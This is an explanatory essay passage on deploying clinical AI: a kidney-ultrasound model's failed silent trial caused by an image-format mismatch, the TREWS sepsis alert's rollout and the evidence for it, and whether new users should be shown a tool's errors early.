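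*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. On held-out cases from the original data, it had a 90% chance of ranking a random obstructed kidney above a random unobstructed one. On new patients between August and December 2020, that chance was 50%, the same as guessing. At the threshold the researchers had chosen, the model flagged every kidney.

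The new patients were younger, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, but adjusting the model for age and side raised the score only to 0.51. The main problem was the file format. The model had learned from JPEG images, while the new images were PNG files. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs before analysing them, the score rose to 0.85. They then retrained the model with the new cases and ran a second silent trial, in which it scored 0.91.

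Doctors using the first version would have seen it flag every kidney. When a tool makes such errors in a silent trial, its first users don't lose trust in it and infants aren't sent for needless tests.

A silent trial also shows how a tool performs on the hospital's own patients, which is more useful to its doctors than a general accuracy figure. In the second silent trial, 75 of 711 kidneys were obstructed. The model flagged 97% of these and correctly cleared 54% of the rest, giving about 73 correct alarms and 293 false ones. Only about one alarm in five was correct, so a doctor should treat an alarm as a reason to investigate further, not to operate.

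Silent trials also make accuracy easier to measure. Once doctors see a tool's warnings, they may treat patients earlier and prevent the predicted outcome, which makes a correct warning look like a false alarm. A silent trial avoids this problem because doctors don't see the warnings. But the outcome used to check the tool may still depend on doctors' judgement. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child had surgery for it, so the model would score badly for disagreeing with a surgeon even when the surgeon was wrong.

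If doctors recorded their own opinions during a silent trial, the hospital would know how often they disagreed with the tool, and which was usually right on each kind of case. A silent trial cannot show how experts will respond to the tool's verdicts, but these records could help the hospital prepare to study that.

Hospitals use silent trials for practical decisions as well. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026), a British health service hid an AI system's output from radiologists and used the results to choose the system's settings. There are no formal guidelines for such trials, according to *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) notes that researchers run and report them in very different ways. Hospital staff who read about a successful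 silent trial elsewhere may therefore not know exactly what it tested.

### The TREWS sepsis alert

Hospital staff took up the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) after a careful introduction. This machine-learning system from Johns Hopkins University warns them when a patient may have sepsis. Five hospitals in Maryland and the Washington area adopted it one after another. At each, educators, including local clinicians, first explained the tool to staff while it ran in the background and engineers monitored how many alerts it produced. Some staff then tried it before the hospital turned it on everywhere.

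An alert appears as an icon in the patient list and does not interrupt anyone's work. A doctor can open it, see which factors triggered it and record whether she thinks the patient has sepsis.

Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 doctors and nurses who used TREWS at one of these hospitals between October 2018 and April 2019. All preferred TREWS to the hospital's previous alert, which applied fixed thresholds and repeatedly warned them about the same patient. None fully understood the TREWS model, and they did not think that understanding its logic in a particular case would change their decision.

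They had instead come to trust TREWS by watching how it behaved with different patients, hearing colleagues or department heads recommend it, and learning how researchers had tested it. Of these, watching it with different patients is the most likely to show a doctor when to doubt it. One emergency doctor also wanted to know whether the patients in the validation study resembled the doctor's own.

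The clinicians also influenced the design. They wanted to confirm an alert by examining the patient, so the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before raising one. This made alerts easier to check but gave up some of the early warning a predictive tool could provide. When Henry and colleagues asked the clinicians what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, they suggested evidence from clinical trials, or seeing that patients whose alerts they had dismissed turned out to have sepsis.

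A follow-up study covered all five hospitals for up to two years. TREWS screened 469,419 patient visits and raised an alert on 31,591. Clinicians recorded a judgement on 89% of these alerts, and on 73% within three hours. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from another tool, the Epic Sepsis Model, in 2023. The paper attributes part of the difference to clinicians' role in designing TREWS, but the two tools also differed in their training data, their definition of sepsis and the support they received.

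A high response rate does not show that clinicians relied on the alerts appropriately. The next table gives better evidence of whether they did. Its second row is calculated from the study's totals. "Sepsis" means that the patient met the researchers' criteria in a later review of the records.

| Alerts that clinicians judged | Confirmed | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Patient had sepsis (about 7,600) | 71% | 29% |
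| Patient did not (about 20,650) | 25% | 75% |

Clinicians were almost three times as likely to confirm an alert when the patient had sepsis, so they were not approving alerts indiscriminately. Some of the apparent mistakes may not be mistakes, because doctors have no agreed way of identifying sepsis from records. The table also can't show what the clinicians would have thought without the alert.

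When a clinician confirmed an alert within three hours, the median time from alert to antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter than when clinicians dismissed the alert or did not judge it in time. This comparison adjusts for differences between patients such as age, symptoms and severity of illness. Earlier antibiotics are associated with fewer deaths from sepsis.

But doctors confirm an alert when they think the patient has sepsis, and a doctor who thinks so will order antibiotics. Suppose the alert has no effect, and 70 of 100 patients have obvious symptoms and get antibiotics after one hour, while the other 30 have subtle symptoms and get them after four. If doctors confirm only the obvious cases, the confirmed patients will still get antibiotics three hours sooner than the rest. Clinicians did dismiss alerts more often when patients lacked key symptoms of sepsis. The researchers could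 adjust for symptoms in the records, but not for everything a doctor noticed at the bedside.

The same problem affects the finding that fewer patients died. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* attributes lower mortality and shorter organ failure to a "trial" of TREWS, but *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) calls it a cohort study, meaning that nobody assigned patients to the alert at random. Some of the researchers also had a financial interest in TREWS, since Henry, her colleague Suchi Saria and the university are entitled to revenue from a company that licenses the technology.

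The same review describes a randomised trial in Thailand of a different sepsis alert, which provides better evidence that such alerts can speed up treatment. With the alert, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% under ordinary care. This suggests that alerts can help, but it doesn't show that the way Johns Hopkins introduced TREWS would work elsewhere.

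### A clean start or a representative one

TREWS failed to flag 18% of the patients who had sepsis. A doctor who had only seen it catch cases might come to take the lack of an alert as reassurance. Several clinicians Henry and colleagues interviewed worried about over-reliance, and one had seen people stop assessing patients for themselves once they had a tool's instructions to follow.

This worry is a reason not to shield new users from a tool's errors, which is the obvious way to prevent the damage that early errors do. Coverity's experience with new customers supports an error-free start, as does the lasting loss of reliance in *When Algorithms Err*. In He's experiment, an exercise that exposed an AI system's weaknesses made people rely on it less but not more appropriately. But most of Bahner's students, who had practised with a tool that made no errors, overlooked its first miss. Dratsch's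 radiologists also followed many wrong suggestions after seeing ten correct ones, but that study had no group with a different start.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the users were in different positions. Coverity's customers could refuse to buy the tool, so a bad start could end its use. Bahner's students had to keep working with the aid, and the danger was that they would stop watching the system. A clean start is easier to defend for an optional tool whose verdicts people will check anyway, such as a code reviewer that supplies failing tests. Exposure to failures matters more when the tool is always on and a miss could go unnoticed until it does serious harm.

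A representative start is also hard to arrange. If a tool is right 98% of the time, the first ten cases have an 82% chance of including no errors. A new user would need about 150 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing an error. Trainers who want everyone to see failures have to show more of them than users would see in normal use. They should tell users this, or users may conclude that the tool is much worse than it is.

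A hospital could combine the two approaches by using a silent trial to find and fix the crudest errors, such as the problem with image formats in Toronto, and then training its doctors on examples of the errors that remain, including both misses and false alarms. The doctors would then learn the tool's real weaknesses before any patient depended on them to catch its errors.

To find out whether this works, the hospital could randomly assign new users to practise either on cases that include some of the tool's errors or on cases that include none. Six months later, it could compare how many of the tool's correct verdicts each group followed, how many of its wrong ones they rejected and how many people had stopped using it. Counting only those who still used the tool would hide the main risk of showing people errors early, which is that they stop using it.
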